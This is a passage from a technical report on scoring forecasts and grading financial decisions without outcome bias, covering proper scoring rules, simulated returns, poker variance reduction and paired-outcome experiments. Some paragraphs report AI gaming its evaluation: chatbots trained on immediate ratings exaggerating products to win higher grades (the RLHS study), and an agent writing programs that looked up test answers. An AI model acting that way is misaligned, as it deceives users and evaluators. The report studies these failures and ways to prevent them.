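The logarithmic score reveals soonest that the 1% forecast is too low. Beta(2,8) is the slowest because it puts little weight near zero. No choice of weights removes the effect of luck. Under any of these rules, the 10% forecast beats the 3% forecast once the observed default rate passes some point between the two, and the weights only move that point. The comparison needs at least 24 loans. A lender should therefore choose the rule based on which errors are expensive. In the running example, the 1% forecast leads to the correct decision and the 5.5% forecast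 to a mistaken refusal, but someone setting aside reserves against losses would prefer the 5.5% forecast.

### Scoring a distribution of returns

A return can take any value, so the forecast is a whole distribution, described by the probability $F(z)$ that the return will be $z$ or less. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier score to the event "the return is $z$ or less" and adds up the results over every $z$:

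$$\text{CRPS}(F,x)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{x\le z\}\big)^2dz=E|X-x|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|,$$

where $x$ is the realized return and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form is convenient for simulated returns, because it needs only a sample. As Gneiting and Raftery note, the result is in the same units as the return, and for a forecast of a single number it is just the absolute error.

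The fund manager in the earlier example has returns above the index that average 2% a year with a standard deviation of 4%. A client who forecasts this distribution correctly has an expected CRPS of 2.26 percentage points. A client who gets the spread right but expects no outperformance has an expected score of 2.54. Forecasting 2% with complete certainty gives 3.19, so false certainty worsens the score more than missing the outperformance does. The gap between 2.26 and 2.54 would take roughly 65 years of annual returns to reach two standard errors, about four times the 15 years needed for the t-statistic. It takes longer because the comparison depends on whether returns are above or below a midpoint of about 1%, which is only half as far from the true mean of 2% as zero is.

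Some advisers would rather give a range. An adviser's 95% ranges can contain 95% of returns and still be bad. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts by three methods whose ranges all contained about 95% of the results. The method with the narrowest ranges on average shrank them to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest. It scored 10.64 on the interval score, a proper rule that adds the width of the range to a penalty for each miss, which was worse than the 9.55 for the correct ranges.

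Risk managers mostly care about bad returns. Value at risk is the return that an investment will fall below with only a small probability $\alpha$, such as 5% (banks usually quote it as a positive loss). The quantile loss scores a stated value $r$:

$$L_\alpha(r,x)=(x-r)\big(\alpha-\mathbf 1\{x<r\}\big).$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the penalty is 0.95 for each point by which the return falls short of $r$ and 0.05 for each point by which it exceeds $r$. Raising $r$ slightly therefore increases the penalty by 0.95 per point in the cases below it and reduces the penalty by 0.05 per point in the cases above it. The two effects balance when 5% of cases lie below $r$, so forecasters again minimize their expected penalty by reporting their true estimate of the 5% quantile.

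### Expected shortfall

Value at risk can miss a danger completely. For the 3% loan, the 5% value at risk is a gain of 5, because defaults make up less than 5% of cases. Expected shortfall is the average return in the worst 5% of cases, three points of which are defaults and two repayments:

$$\frac{3\times(-100)+2\times5}{5}=-58.$$

If the PD rose to 4%, expected shortfall would drop to −79 and value at risk would not move.

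No scoring function for expected shortfall alone always makes the true figure the best report. The loan and an investment that is certain to lose 58 both have an expected shortfall of −58. If a coin toss decides which one the bank holds, the worst 5% of cases consist of 1.5 percentage points at −100 and 3.5 at −58, which average −70.6. A scoring function that made −58 the best report for both would also make it the best report for the coin toss, because any report's expected score under the coin toss is the average of its expected scores for the two. The correct report for the coin toss is −70.6, so no such function exists.

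Variance can't be scored alone either, although, as Waghmare and Ziegel explain, it can be scored together with the mean. Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that expected shortfall can be scored together with value at risk. One score that works, for a stated value at risk $v$ and a stated expected shortfall $e$ below zero, is

$$S(v,e;x)=\frac1e\left[v-\frac{\max(v-x,0)}{\alpha}\right]+\ln(-e).$$

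The average of the bracket is largest when $v$ is the true value at risk, and its maximum is the true expected shortfall, $E$. Since $e$ is negative, a larger bracket gives a lower loss, so the forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting the true value at risk. The expected loss is then $E/e+\ln(-e)$, which is lowest at $e=E$.

Proper scores are poor at detecting errors in forecasts of the most extreme events. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that for any distribution there is another with a different kind of tail and an almost identical expected score. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about once-in-a-century crashes with almost no effect on their expected score. Weighted versions of the CRPS emphasize large losses more, but they don't remove the problem.

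### Good forecasts and good decisions

A loan officer can correctly forecast a 3% chance of default and still make a bad decision, either by refusing a borrower who should have been approved or by setting an interest rate too low to cover the risk.

People may also ignore an improvement in the forecast. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked 175 online workers to act as loan officers and rate how likely they were to approve each loan before and after seeing a model's prediction. Recalibration had lowered the model's Brier score from 0.1423 to 0.1371, but the workers' ratings followed the recalibrated predictions no more closely than the original ones. The ratings did follow the predictions more closely when the researchers distorted the calibrated probabilities to offset the way people misperceive them, for example by showing 90% for a true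 80%. Those distorted figures would have scored worse than the calibrated ones. The study measured agreement with the model, not the quality of the decisions, so it doesn't establish that the distorted figures led to better lending.

### Forecasters who gain by misreporting

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximizes their expected score by reporting their true belief, but one who is paid according to the score may have a different goal. Suppose an officer receives a payment of $1-(p-y)^2$ for a single forecast, has no other money, and is risk-averse, valuing money by its logarithm. If the officer believes the probability of default is 3%, their best choice is to state about 12%. This slightly reduces the payment if the loan is repaid but avoids a payment close to zero if it defaults. A lender relying on the 12% figure would refuse the loan. The distortion shrinks quickly as the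 payment becomes smaller relative to the officer's wealth. With savings of ten times the maximum payment, the same officer would state 3.3%.

Prizes for the best score distort forecasts in the other direction. If ten officers all believe and state a 3% default probability for each of 100 similar loans, they tie for the lowest Brier score and each receives a tenth of the prize. An officer who states 2% instead wins the whole prize if no more than two loans default, which has a probability of 42% if defaults are independent.

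Paying for the margin over colleagues' average score avoids this, because an officer can't change what the colleagues score. Ye and colleagues prove a similar result for training. Subtracting a group's average reward keeps the honest probability optimal, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can shift the optimum. Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe, also pays for a margin. Each participant may replace the current forecast and later receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's.

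### Loans that take years to resolve

A default forecast for a five-year loan can take five years to score. Leaving out unfinished loans is a poor solution, because the loans that finish early are not typical. Tiwari kept only fully repaid or written-off loans, and the sample shrank from 169,300 loans for 2017 to 56,311 for 2018, probably because many of the newer loans were still running.

It is better to forecast when a loan will default as well as whether it will. If the loan defaults in month $t$, the logarithmic score uses the probability that the forecaster gave to that month. If the loan is still in good standing at month $t$, the score uses the probability that the forecaster gave to it lasting that long without a default. After two years without a default, an officer who gave a PD of 3% a year has a loss of $-\ln(0.97^2)=0.06$, and one who gave 10% a year has a loss of 0.21. Waghmare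 and Ziegel report that this rule is proper, but later research found that several popular alternatives for unfinished cases, including a version of the CRPS, were not proper. The rule assumes that records stop for reasons unrelated to risk, and this assumption fails when borrowers refinance and leave early because their finances have improved, as often happens.

Lenders can also get more scores from each outcome by asking for a new forecast every few months. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 dated forecasts this way. But forecasts about the same loan are all scored against the same outcome, so four of them provide much less evidence than forecasts about four separate loans.

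### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

A bank that can't wait for defaults can score each officer against the others. Several officers read the same file and independently state a PD. Each receives the loss $(p-m)^2$, where $p$ is the officer's own forecast and $m$ is the average of the others' forecasts. Economists call this peer prediction. The label is outcome-blind and available the same day. If the colleagues average 3%, a 10% forecast scores 0.0049 worse than a 3% forecast. When the bank scored against defaults, it took 95 loans to distinguish the same gap from noise.

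An officer whose forecast is scored against the colleagues' average under the Brier score does best by reporting the average they are likely to give. This matches the officer's own belief only if the officer expects them to be right on average. Suppose one officer has heard a warning by phone and believes the PD is 20%, while the colleagues, who have only the file, say 3%. Reporting 20% brings a penalty of 0.0289 and reporting 3% brings none, so the officer has a reason to leave the warning out of the forecast.

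This scoring also misses errors that the officers share. If an outdated credit model leads the colleagues to an average forecast of 8%, the 10% forecast scores better than the correct 3%. Officers who agree to write 5% on every file without reading it will all get perfect scores. A bank can discourage this by scoring a random sample of the forecasts against actual defaults, but it must then wait for those loans to resolve, and luck will again affect the scores.

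## Grading a portfolio against simulated returns

An evaluator can use simulated returns to grade an adviser's portfolio, whereas proper scoring rules grade only the forecast behind it. This keeps market luck out of the grade, but any error in the model that generates the returns can distort it.

### From the decision file to a grade

The grader first freezes the decision file: the portfolio, its rebalancing rule, the client's goals and other wealth, and the prices on the decision date. The grader then fits a return model using only data from before that date. Including even a few later months would let the outcome influence the grade, because a model fitted to data that includes a crash gives crashes a higher probability than the earlier data could justify. Next, the grader draws many paths from the model, each a possible history of joint returns for all the assets over the client's horizon.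 The grader applies the portfolio to every path, including trading costs, to get a list of final values $W_1,\dots,W_N$.

The last step turns this list into a grade, using a measure that the grader chose before drawing any paths. The simplest is the average. Expected utility instead averages $u(W)$, where the function $u$ describes how much the client values each level of wealth. The certainty equivalent converts that average back into money:

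$$CE=u^{-1}\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}u(W_i)\right).$$

The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that the client would value as much as the uncertain portfolio. A grader can also apply a tail-risk limit, for example by failing any portfolio whose average loss in the worst 5% of paths exceeds 20%. Two portfolios are best compared on the same paths, so that an unusually good set of paths helps both.

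### The two advisers

The risky asset from the running example needs no simulation, because its odds are known. Suppose it pays off. The client whose adviser put in 85 points ends with 312.5, and the client whose adviser put in 15 ends with 137.5. Anyone grading by results would prefer the first adviser. Under logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalents are

$$CE_{15}=e^{\frac13\ln137.5+\frac23\ln85}\approx 99.8,\qquad CE_{85}=e^{\frac13\ln312.5+\frac23\ln15}\approx 41.3.$$

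Under logarithmic utility, the grade reverses. A client who starts with 100 points and invests 85 would accept a sure 41 points in place of the gamble. The 15-point investment is also slightly too large. The best amount is 6.7 points, which gives a certainty equivalent of 100.5.

A risk-neutral grader would compare only the averages, 102.5 and 114.2, and prefer 85. The verdict therefore depends on the choice of utility function. In the standard family that includes risk neutrality (a risk aversion of 0) and logarithmic utility (1), the preference switches at a risk aversion of about 0.14.

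The grade also depends on the client's other wealth. The figures above assume that the client owns only these 100 points. If the client has another 900 in safe assets, then under the same logarithmic utility the 85-point investment is worth 105.0 and the 15-point investment 102.2, so the larger one scores higher. A grader who could choose the utility function or the client's wealth after seeing the result could justify either verdict.

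### Three ways to draw returns

Real assets don't come with stated odds, so the grader needs a return model. Parametric simulation draws returns from a formula, such as a normal distribution with the historical mean and variance. The assumptions are easy to inspect, and the formula can produce losses larger than any on record, but it may be wrong. He and Rachev (2025), in *Long-Range Dependence in Financial Markets*, examined nine stock indices and commodity and energy funds from 2011 to 2025 and rejected the normal distribution for all nine. They also describe volatility clustering, the tendency of turbulent days to follow turbulent days. A formula that draws each day independently therefore understates how often bad days come in runs.

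The block bootstrap cuts the historical record into blocks of, for example, 63 trading days and joins randomly chosen blocks into new histories. This preserves how assets moved together each day and the order of days within a block. It loses any pattern longer than a block, and no simulated day can be worse than the worst day on record.

Learned market generators are neural networks trained to produce series resembling the historical ones. They can produce days that never happened, and no one has to specify a formula. However, *Deep Generative Models for Synthetic Financial Data* (2025) reports that one type, the variational autoencoder, smooths out extreme moves, which distorts risk estimates. He and Rachev found that another type, the Quant GAN, reproduced the frequency of extreme returns but not how slowly volatility settles after a shock.

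A more elaborate simulation method does not necessarily match future returns much better. Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Portfolios*, fitted a generator to 3,020 days of returns on 433 US stocks and compared its output with returns from 605 later days. The table shows the median distance between simulated and actual returns, in units of 0.0001.

| Return model | Distance on the days used for fitting | Distance on later days |
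|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 3.19 | 2.69 |
| Student-t distribution (allows more extreme returns) | 0.65 | 2.40 |
| Learned generator | 1.45 | 2.26 |

The Student-t formula looked far better than the generator on the fitted data and slightly worse on the later data. A grader who picked a model by how well it fitted past data would have learned little about how well it would perform on later data.

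These distances also treat each stock separately, but a grade depends on the whole portfolio. Cetingoz and Lehalle tested a strategy that buys the stocks that did worst over the past few days and bets against those that did best. With a five-day window, its Sharpe ratio (average return divided by standard deviation) was 0.75 in the period used for fitting and 0.77 in the period after it. Its median Sharpe ratio was 0.70 in the block bootstrap and 0.08 in the generator's histories. A grader using the generator would therefore have labeled a strategy that worked in both periods as nearly worthless.

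Cetingoz and Lehalle trace the problem to the usual practice of training generators to match the overall distribution of returns. This rewards accuracy about the largest common movements, such as the rise and fall of the whole market. A portfolio that buys some stocks and shorts others cancels most of those movements and depends on the small ones that remain. In their analysis, an equal error in the direction of a common movement disturbs the optimal portfolio in proportion to $1/\lambda_k-1/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of that movement and $\lambda_1$ is the variance of the largest one. If the variances are 100, 50 and 1, an error in the direction of the smallest movement disturbs the portfolio 99 times as much as an equal error in the direction of the middle one.

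### One error in every label

For a portfolio holding all 433 stocks equally, the average return was 19.9% a year in the simulations, but the actual return in the later period was 6.0%. The Sharpe ratio was 1.09 in the simulations and 0.33 in reality. Simulated volatility was almost right, at 18.5% against an actual 18.0%. The generator's average returns came from the fitted years, which were good for US stocks. The later period lasted only about two and a half years, too short to prove that the averages were wrong. Still, the simulations matched volatility better than average returns, which is a reason to trust a simulated grade more when it depends on a risk limit than when it depends on average returns.

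Simulating more returns does not correct an error in the model that generates them. Cetingoz and Lehalle prove that as the number of simulated returns grows, the estimate converges to the value the model implies. If that value is further from the truth than the grader can tolerate, the chance of getting an acceptable estimate approaches zero.

Suppose the grader's model gives the risky asset a 1/3 chance of paying off, but the true chance is 1/4. The 85-point investment then loses 10.6 points on average, but a risk-neutral grader labels it as a gain of 14.2. This error of 24.8 points is the same every time. The realized result has a standard deviation of 129 points, so it is a much worse label for one decision, but its errors average out over independent investments. The average result of 27 such investments is about as accurate as the simulated label, and an average over more than 27 is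 more accurate.

### A policy that finds the error

The error does more harm when the labels are used to train a policy, a model that learns to make the choices that get the best labels. Suppose the policy chooses among 20 funds, none of which really beats the market, and the return model's estimates of their average returns have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The fund with the best simulated return will appear to beat the market by 3.7 points on average, or by 5.0 points if there are 100 funds. Realized returns also produce false winners, but usually different ones each year. The simulated labels favor the same false winners in every round of training, so the policy learns to choose funds whose returns the model overestimates.

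A policy can also raise its grade by misleading the person grading it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using chatbots that give shopping advice. If raters judge the advice right after the conversation, a chatbot can get a higher grade by exaggerating a product's merits. Under RLHS, a language model first simulates what the buyer does and how the product turns out, and the rater sees this before judging the advice. The simulated outcome comes from the product's real features, not from the chatbot's description, so exaggerating no longer raises the grade.

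Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in each way. The regret rate was 23% with the RLHS chatbot and 64% with the conventional one. Satisfaction right after the conversation was almost identical, at 3.69 and 3.74 out of 5, so those ratings did not reveal the difference in regret.

A separate simulator would stop an adviser from gaining by talking up a fund, but the adviser could still gain by choosing a fund whose returns the simulator overestimates. Raters would also need to see the whole distribution of simulated returns, because a single return depends partly on luck and could reintroduce outcome bias. The shopping study largely avoided this problem because a product either had the required feature or did not.

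### Checking the return model

Using several return models helps if their errors are different. In the example with 20 funds, averaging four models with independent errors would halve the false advantage, from 3.7 points to 1.9. But models fitted to the same market history tend to have correlated errors. If the correlation is 0.8, averaging four models would only reduce the false advantage to 3.4 points. It is therefore more useful to combine models with different assumptions, such as a block bootstrap and a formula with deliberately low average returns, than to fit the same generator four times.

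In a stress scenario, the grader changes an assumption to test whether the grade still holds. Here the grader varies the chance that the risky asset pays off.

| Grade | Chance of 1/4 | Chance of 1/3 | Chance of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points, logarithmic utility | 95.9 | 99.8 | 108.1 |
| 85 points, logarithmic utility | 32.0 | 41.3 | 68.5 |
| 15 points, average | 98.1 | 102.5 | 111.3 |
| 85 points, average | 89.4 | 114.2 | 163.8 |

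Under logarithmic utility, 15 is better than 85 unless the chance is above 68%, so the label would stay the same even if the model had a large error. The risk-neutral preference for 85 reverses if the chance falls below 28.6%, which is less than five points under the stated figure. A cautious grader could label only the decisions where the ranking holds in every scenario, but that would leave some unlabeled, probably including many of the close ones.

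The grader can also test the return model before using it. *Beyond Visual Realism* (2026) argues that general measures of distance are not enough, and checks specific market features such as extreme returns and volatility clustering. The test in *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) is closer to how a grader would use the model. It runs 65 trading strategies on real and simulated returns and compares the size of their rare losses. The paper also applies the Kupiec test, which counts how often losses exceed the stated value at risk.

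Passing the Kupiec test is weak evidence that a model measures risk accurately. Over 1,000 days, losses should exceed the 5% value at risk on about 50 days, and the test accepts any count from 38 to 64. If the days were independent, a model that understated risk, with losses exceeding its value at risk on 6% of days, would still pass about 70% of the time.

Cetingoz and Lehalle propose treating the fitted generator as if it were the real market, drawing 12 years of returns from it, and training a second generator on those returns. Since they can work out the first generator's properties as precisely as they like, they can check whether the second one recovered them without relying on a short stretch of later data. For the strategy of buying recent losers, the second generator did reasonably well with windows of up to about a month and poorly beyond that. They present the test only as a way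 to reject bad models, because a generator could recover its own behavior perfectly and still be wrong about the market.

### Subtracting luck from the realized result

Poker researchers have a method that keeps the realized result and removes an estimate of the luck in it. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, start from the chips that a player won or lost. For each chance event, such as the deal of a card, they add a correction:

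$$\text{adjusted result}=\text{result}+\sum_{\text{events}}\big(E[u]-u(\text{what happened})\big),$$

where $u$ is an estimate of how good the player's position is after the event. A lucky card makes the correction negative and an unlucky one makes it positive. Because the probabilities of the cards are known, each correction averages exactly zero, however poor the estimate $u$ is. The adjusted result is therefore right on average, and a better $u$ only makes it less noisy.

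The same calculation works for the risky asset. Suppose the grader knows the 1/3 chance but wrongly believes that the asset gains 150% when it pays off, instead of 250%. The grader's estimates for the 85-point investment are 227.5 after a win and 15 after a loss, or 85.8 on average. The adjusted result is 312.5 + 85.8 − 227.5, or 170.8, after a win and 85.8 after a loss. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 114.2, the correct figure, and the gap between a win and a loss shrinks from 297.5 to 85. With the same wrong belief, a grader who relied on simulation alone would have labeled the investment 85.8, an average loss.

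AIVAT also corrects for a player's own random choices when the player's strategy is known. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, correcting for the cards alone cut the standard deviation of the result per hand from 26.0 chips to 21.3, while AIVAT cut it to 8.1. With AIVAT, researchers therefore need only about a tenth as many hands to reach the same conclusion. *PokerSkill* (2026), which evaluates language models at poker, reports a larger reduction with a commercial version of AIVAT, where 5,000 hands give the same precision as about 150,000 without it.

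The method depends on known probabilities, which are rarely available in markets. If the grader uses a probability of 1/3 when the true one is 1/4, the correction for the 85-point investment no longer averages zero. If the payoffs are accurate, the correction adds 24.8 points on average, which equals the error in the simulated label.

A grader comparing two funds can sometimes avoid the problem by subtracting the market's return from both. If a fund's returns have a correlation of 0.9 with the market's, subtracting the right multiple of the market return removes 81% of their variance. The expected market return is still unknown, but it cancels out of the comparison if both funds are equally exposed to the market.

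Evaluators also have to fix the estimate $u$ before anyone looks at the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) tuned $u$ on the same 10,000 poker hands they were evaluating, which were played by the program Pluribus and its human opponents. With one choice of $u$, every player appeared to have won by about 20 times a margin that poker players consider immense, although one player's winnings are another's losses. By tuning $u$ separately for each player, they could "prove" either that the player had won or that the player had lost. An investment firm that adjusted its return model after seeing which managers made money could likewise make a manager's results look good or bad.

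### Loans with a known chance of default

A real loan shows only whether the borrower defaulted, so nobody can check a simulated label against the true probability of default. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating the borrowers. A simulated company defaults if its debt payments exceed its resources, which depend on factors such as cash generation and access to refinancing, plus a random adjustment that no lender can observe. A memo describes some of these factors in ordinary English. Averaging the default outcome across all the hidden circumstances that fit the memo, weighted by how likely each one is, gives the exact probability of default.

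One memo describes a healthcare company in a recession with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing. The company's chance of default is 12.3%, compared with 21.1% for all companies in the simulation. Under the running example's payoffs, approving the loan should be labeled "wrong" whether or not the company defaults.

Dai and colleagues grade a forecast $q$ by its distance from the true probability $p$:

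$$KL=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The score is the amount by which the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is worse than that of a forecaster who knows the true probability. Someone who gave the healthcare company the average figure of 21.1% would score 0.026 on that memo. With real defaults, an expected gap of that size would reach two standard errors only after about 260 similar loans.

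The simulation also shows how much forecasts worsen when the memo omits relevant information. With every factor in the memo, the best possible forecaster would wrongly predict whether a company defaults in 2.6% of cases. Omitting the company's cash reserves raises the error rate to 10.8%, and also omitting the debt due soon raises it to 16.7%.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues gave an AI agent the realized outcomes of the test cases and asked it to write a program that predicted them. Some programs scored 100% by looking up the answers. When graded against the true probabilities, the programs were less accurate on average than the best achievable from the memos. The experiment supports grading against probabilities instead of outcomes when the decision maker might have access to the outcomes. But the memos use fixed phrases and the simulated economy follows rules that the researchers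 wrote, so a good score does not show that a forecaster can judge real borrowers.

### Testing whether choices follow expected utility

Helzner uses neither outcomes nor a return model, and tests instead whether a decision maker's choices are consistent with maximizing expected utility. In Helzner's model, the probability of choosing option $r$ is

$$P(r)=\frac{e^{\alpha\eta_r}}{\sum_s e^{\alpha\eta_s}},$$

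where $\eta_r$ is the option's expected utility by the decision maker's own beliefs and values. The sensitivity $\alpha$ is zero for someone who chooses at random, and grows without limit as the choices come closer to always picking the best option.

Helzner estimated $\alpha$ for two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on insurance claims and on gambles with urns. The test varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random as it is raised, and collected about 300 choices at each level. For GPT-4o on the gambles, $\alpha$ fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. If two options' expected utilities differ by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is a drop from choosing the better one 90% of the time to 74%. GPT-4o showed a similar decline on the insurance claims. The results for Claude were inconclusive, and on the insurance claims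 the test could not reliably have detected a decline as large as GPT-4o's.

The test needs hundreds of choices, so it can label a decision maker but not a single decision. It also doesn't check whether the decision maker's beliefs are true. An adviser who always invests as if the risky asset had a 1/2 chance of paying off could score as well as one who uses the correct 1/3.

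## How paired-outcome experiments measure outcome bias

A label is free of outcome bias if the grader would have given the same label regardless of the outcome. Nobody can check this on a real loan, because it either defaults or doesn't, but an experimenter can vary the outcome that graders read. In a paired-outcome experiment, graders read the same decision file, each with a randomly assigned good or bad outcome, and the experimenter compares the two groups' labels. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond sampling error comes from the outcome.

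### Medical cases and gambles

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments of this kind. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with chest pain can have a bypass operation that would add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients, and his physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated the decision twice, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The operation succeeded in one version and the man died in the other, with several cases between the two. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Over seven such pairs, the gap averaged 0.70 points.

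Students might have suspected that a physician knew more than the summary mentioned, so Baron and Hershey turned to gambles in which a fair roulette wheel determined the result. In one case, a person could choose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated choosing the gamble at 7.5 if it won and −6.5 if it lost. They also penalized missed gains, rating the choice of the sure $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

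In the last experiment, the better decision had the worse outcome. Students imagined a classmate drawing cards for both of them, and each would win $20 for a red card. In one condition, the classmate drew first from a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck, which is half red. If every share was equally likely at the start, the chance that the mystery deck's next card is red is 2/3 after a red card and 1/3 after a black one. Switching is therefore a mistake after a red card and correct after a black one. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

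### The 2023 replication

Aiyer and colleagues preregistered their replication, setting the hypotheses and exclusion rules before collecting data. They used only the heart operation scenario and showed each of 692 online participants one outcome.

| Who chose the operation | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Gap in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 (0.94 to 1.26) |
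| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 (0.62 to 0.93) |

These effects are large, but the procedure may have enlarged them. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly state whether the operation had succeeded, which drew their attention to the result.

Most participants in the replication also thought that the outcome should count. Their average answers were above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). By contrast, seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked after their first experiment said it should not. Part of the effect in the replication may therefore reflect a different idea of what makes a decision good. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the 44 participants who said the outcome should not count still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success.

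The average also doesn't show that graders disagreed more about the failed operation than the successful one. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.47 after a failure and 0.81 after a success.

### Anesthesiologists reviewing their colleagues

Professional reviewers respond to outcomes too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only the injury by swapping a temporary injury for a permanent one or vice versa. Each reviewer saw one version of each case, according to a conference report by Cooper, in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

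Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. The difference in ratings between the two versions was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. These results can't be explained just by reviewers finding the invented endings odd and becoming suspicious, because that should have lowered the ratings in both cases.

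Some of the shift may have been reasonable. Caplan and colleagues' reviewers read standardized abstracts, and a worse injury could be a clue to what the abstracts left out. Random assignment guarantees that the outcome caused the difference in labels, but calling that difference bias also requires that the file be complete and that the graders believe it is.

### Building the test for loans and trades

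A bank could start with the running example, the loan with a 3% probability of default, which is worth approving. The experimenter writes a second file in which the evidence supports an 8% probability, so that approval at the same payoffs loses 3.4 on average. Each file then has three versions: one in which the borrower repaid, one in which the borrower defaulted in the ninth month, and one with no ending. The endings should not reveal anything new about the borrower's situation at the time of the decision. For example, mentioning that the borrower's business had been in trouble for a year would reveal something a careful officer might have discovered.

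The experimenter should tell participants that the officer knew nothing relevant beyond the file. In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey told participants the same about a physician, and added that other staff performed the operation, so its result could not reflect the physician's surgical skill. A bank could similarly tell participants that another department collects the payments.

Equal numbers of good and bad outcomes make the test more efficient, but they create a problem when each grader reads several files. If a grader sees six loans rated at a 3% chance of default and three of them default, the grader can reasonably doubt the ratings and mark down the officers, because three or more defaults in six such loans would occur only about once in 2,000 times. The experimenter can avoid this by telling graders that the sample deliberately contains equal numbers of defaults and repayments.

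Trade memos are harder to disguise because a grader may recognize the company and remember what its shares did. The experimenter can invent a company, or use a gamble with stated odds and settle it with a real draw, as in experiments where clients reward advisers. The test should include decisions not to buy, given how Baron and Hershey's students treated missed gains.

*Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* (Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues, 2019) uses the version without an ending to divide the gap in ratings into a positive shift, from no outcome to a good one, and a negative shift, from no outcome to a bad one. Among the 46 parents in the study, good outcomes sometimes moved ratings more than bad ones did.

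### Bias and the ability to tell good decisions from bad

The basic estimator is the difference in average label between the two endings of the same file:

$$\hat B=\bar Y_{\text{good ending}}-\bar Y_{\text{bad ending}}.$$

A grader who gives every decision a 4 has a $\hat B$ of zero and is useless. The experimenter therefore also needs the difference between sound and unsound decisions, averaged over the endings:

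$$\hat Q=\bar Y_{\text{sound}}-\bar Y_{\text{unsound}}.$$

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They gave 191 Dutch physicians cases in which care ranged from excellent to poor, with a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The table shows how many physicians called the care adequate in three of the cases.

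| Case | Good outcome | No outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma, below-average care | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Without outcomes, the good care in the abdominal case scored 76 points higher than the poor care in the chest pain case. When the good care ended badly and the poor care ended well, the gap shrank to 20 points. Nearly all of the bias in the abdominal case came from the bad outcome, while most of the bias in the chest pain case came from the good one. Because the two cases involved different illnesses, the 76-point gap reflects more than the quality of care. A loan test can avoid this problem by changing only the evidence for the probability of default (PD). *Lessons from Luck* makes a similar comparison of good and bad decisions with language models.

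Plaum and colleagues also asked physicians how likely a bad outcome had been. In the abdominal case, physicians who had read no outcome said 15%, while those who had read a bad one said 32%. Adding this question to a loan test would help separate hindsight bias from a direct effect of the outcome on the label.

The two estimators are most useful together. Suppose a new protocol cuts $\hat B$ from 1.0 to 0.2 and $\hat Q$ from 2.0 to 0.4. Bias has fallen by 80%, but graders may just be using a narrower part of the scale. The ratio $\hat B/\hat Q$ stays at 0.5, which shows no improvement, because luck still affects grades half as much as the soundness of the decision does.

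### Preferences that flip

Labels for training language models are often preferences between two answers. To test such preferences for outcome bias, an experimenter shows a grader loan files X and Y, with X repaid and Y defaulted, and asks which approval was better. The experimenter then swaps the outcomes and asks the same grader or another one. The preference flips if the answer is X in one comparison and Y in the other.

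The simple share of flips is a poor measure because some preferences flip without any swap. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) repeated identical comparisons with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and found flip rates from 0% on some questions to 46% on another. It is better to subtract flips away from the good outcome from flips toward it. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a grader prefers X when X ended well and Y badly, and $p_0$ the chance after the swap. If the two judgments are independent, the net share is

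$$p_1(1-p_0)-(1-p_1)p_0=p_1-p_0.$$

For two equally good files with $p_1$ at 60% and $p_0$ at 40%, preferences flip 52% of the time. The rate would be 50% if graders ignored the endings and chose at random, so the raw share barely reflects the bias. The net share is 20 points. In the reward model described earlier, the good ending would be worth $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 on the scale of $r$.

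Baron and Hershey's ratings allow a similar subtraction. In their first experiment, students rated the successful case higher in 44% of pairs and the failed case higher in 9%, a difference of 35 percentage points. For the gambles, the difference was 48 points.

### How many graders

A protocol that works should leave only a small residual bias, and small differences need large samples. If labels have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each grader rates one file, the number of graders needed for each ending is

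$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

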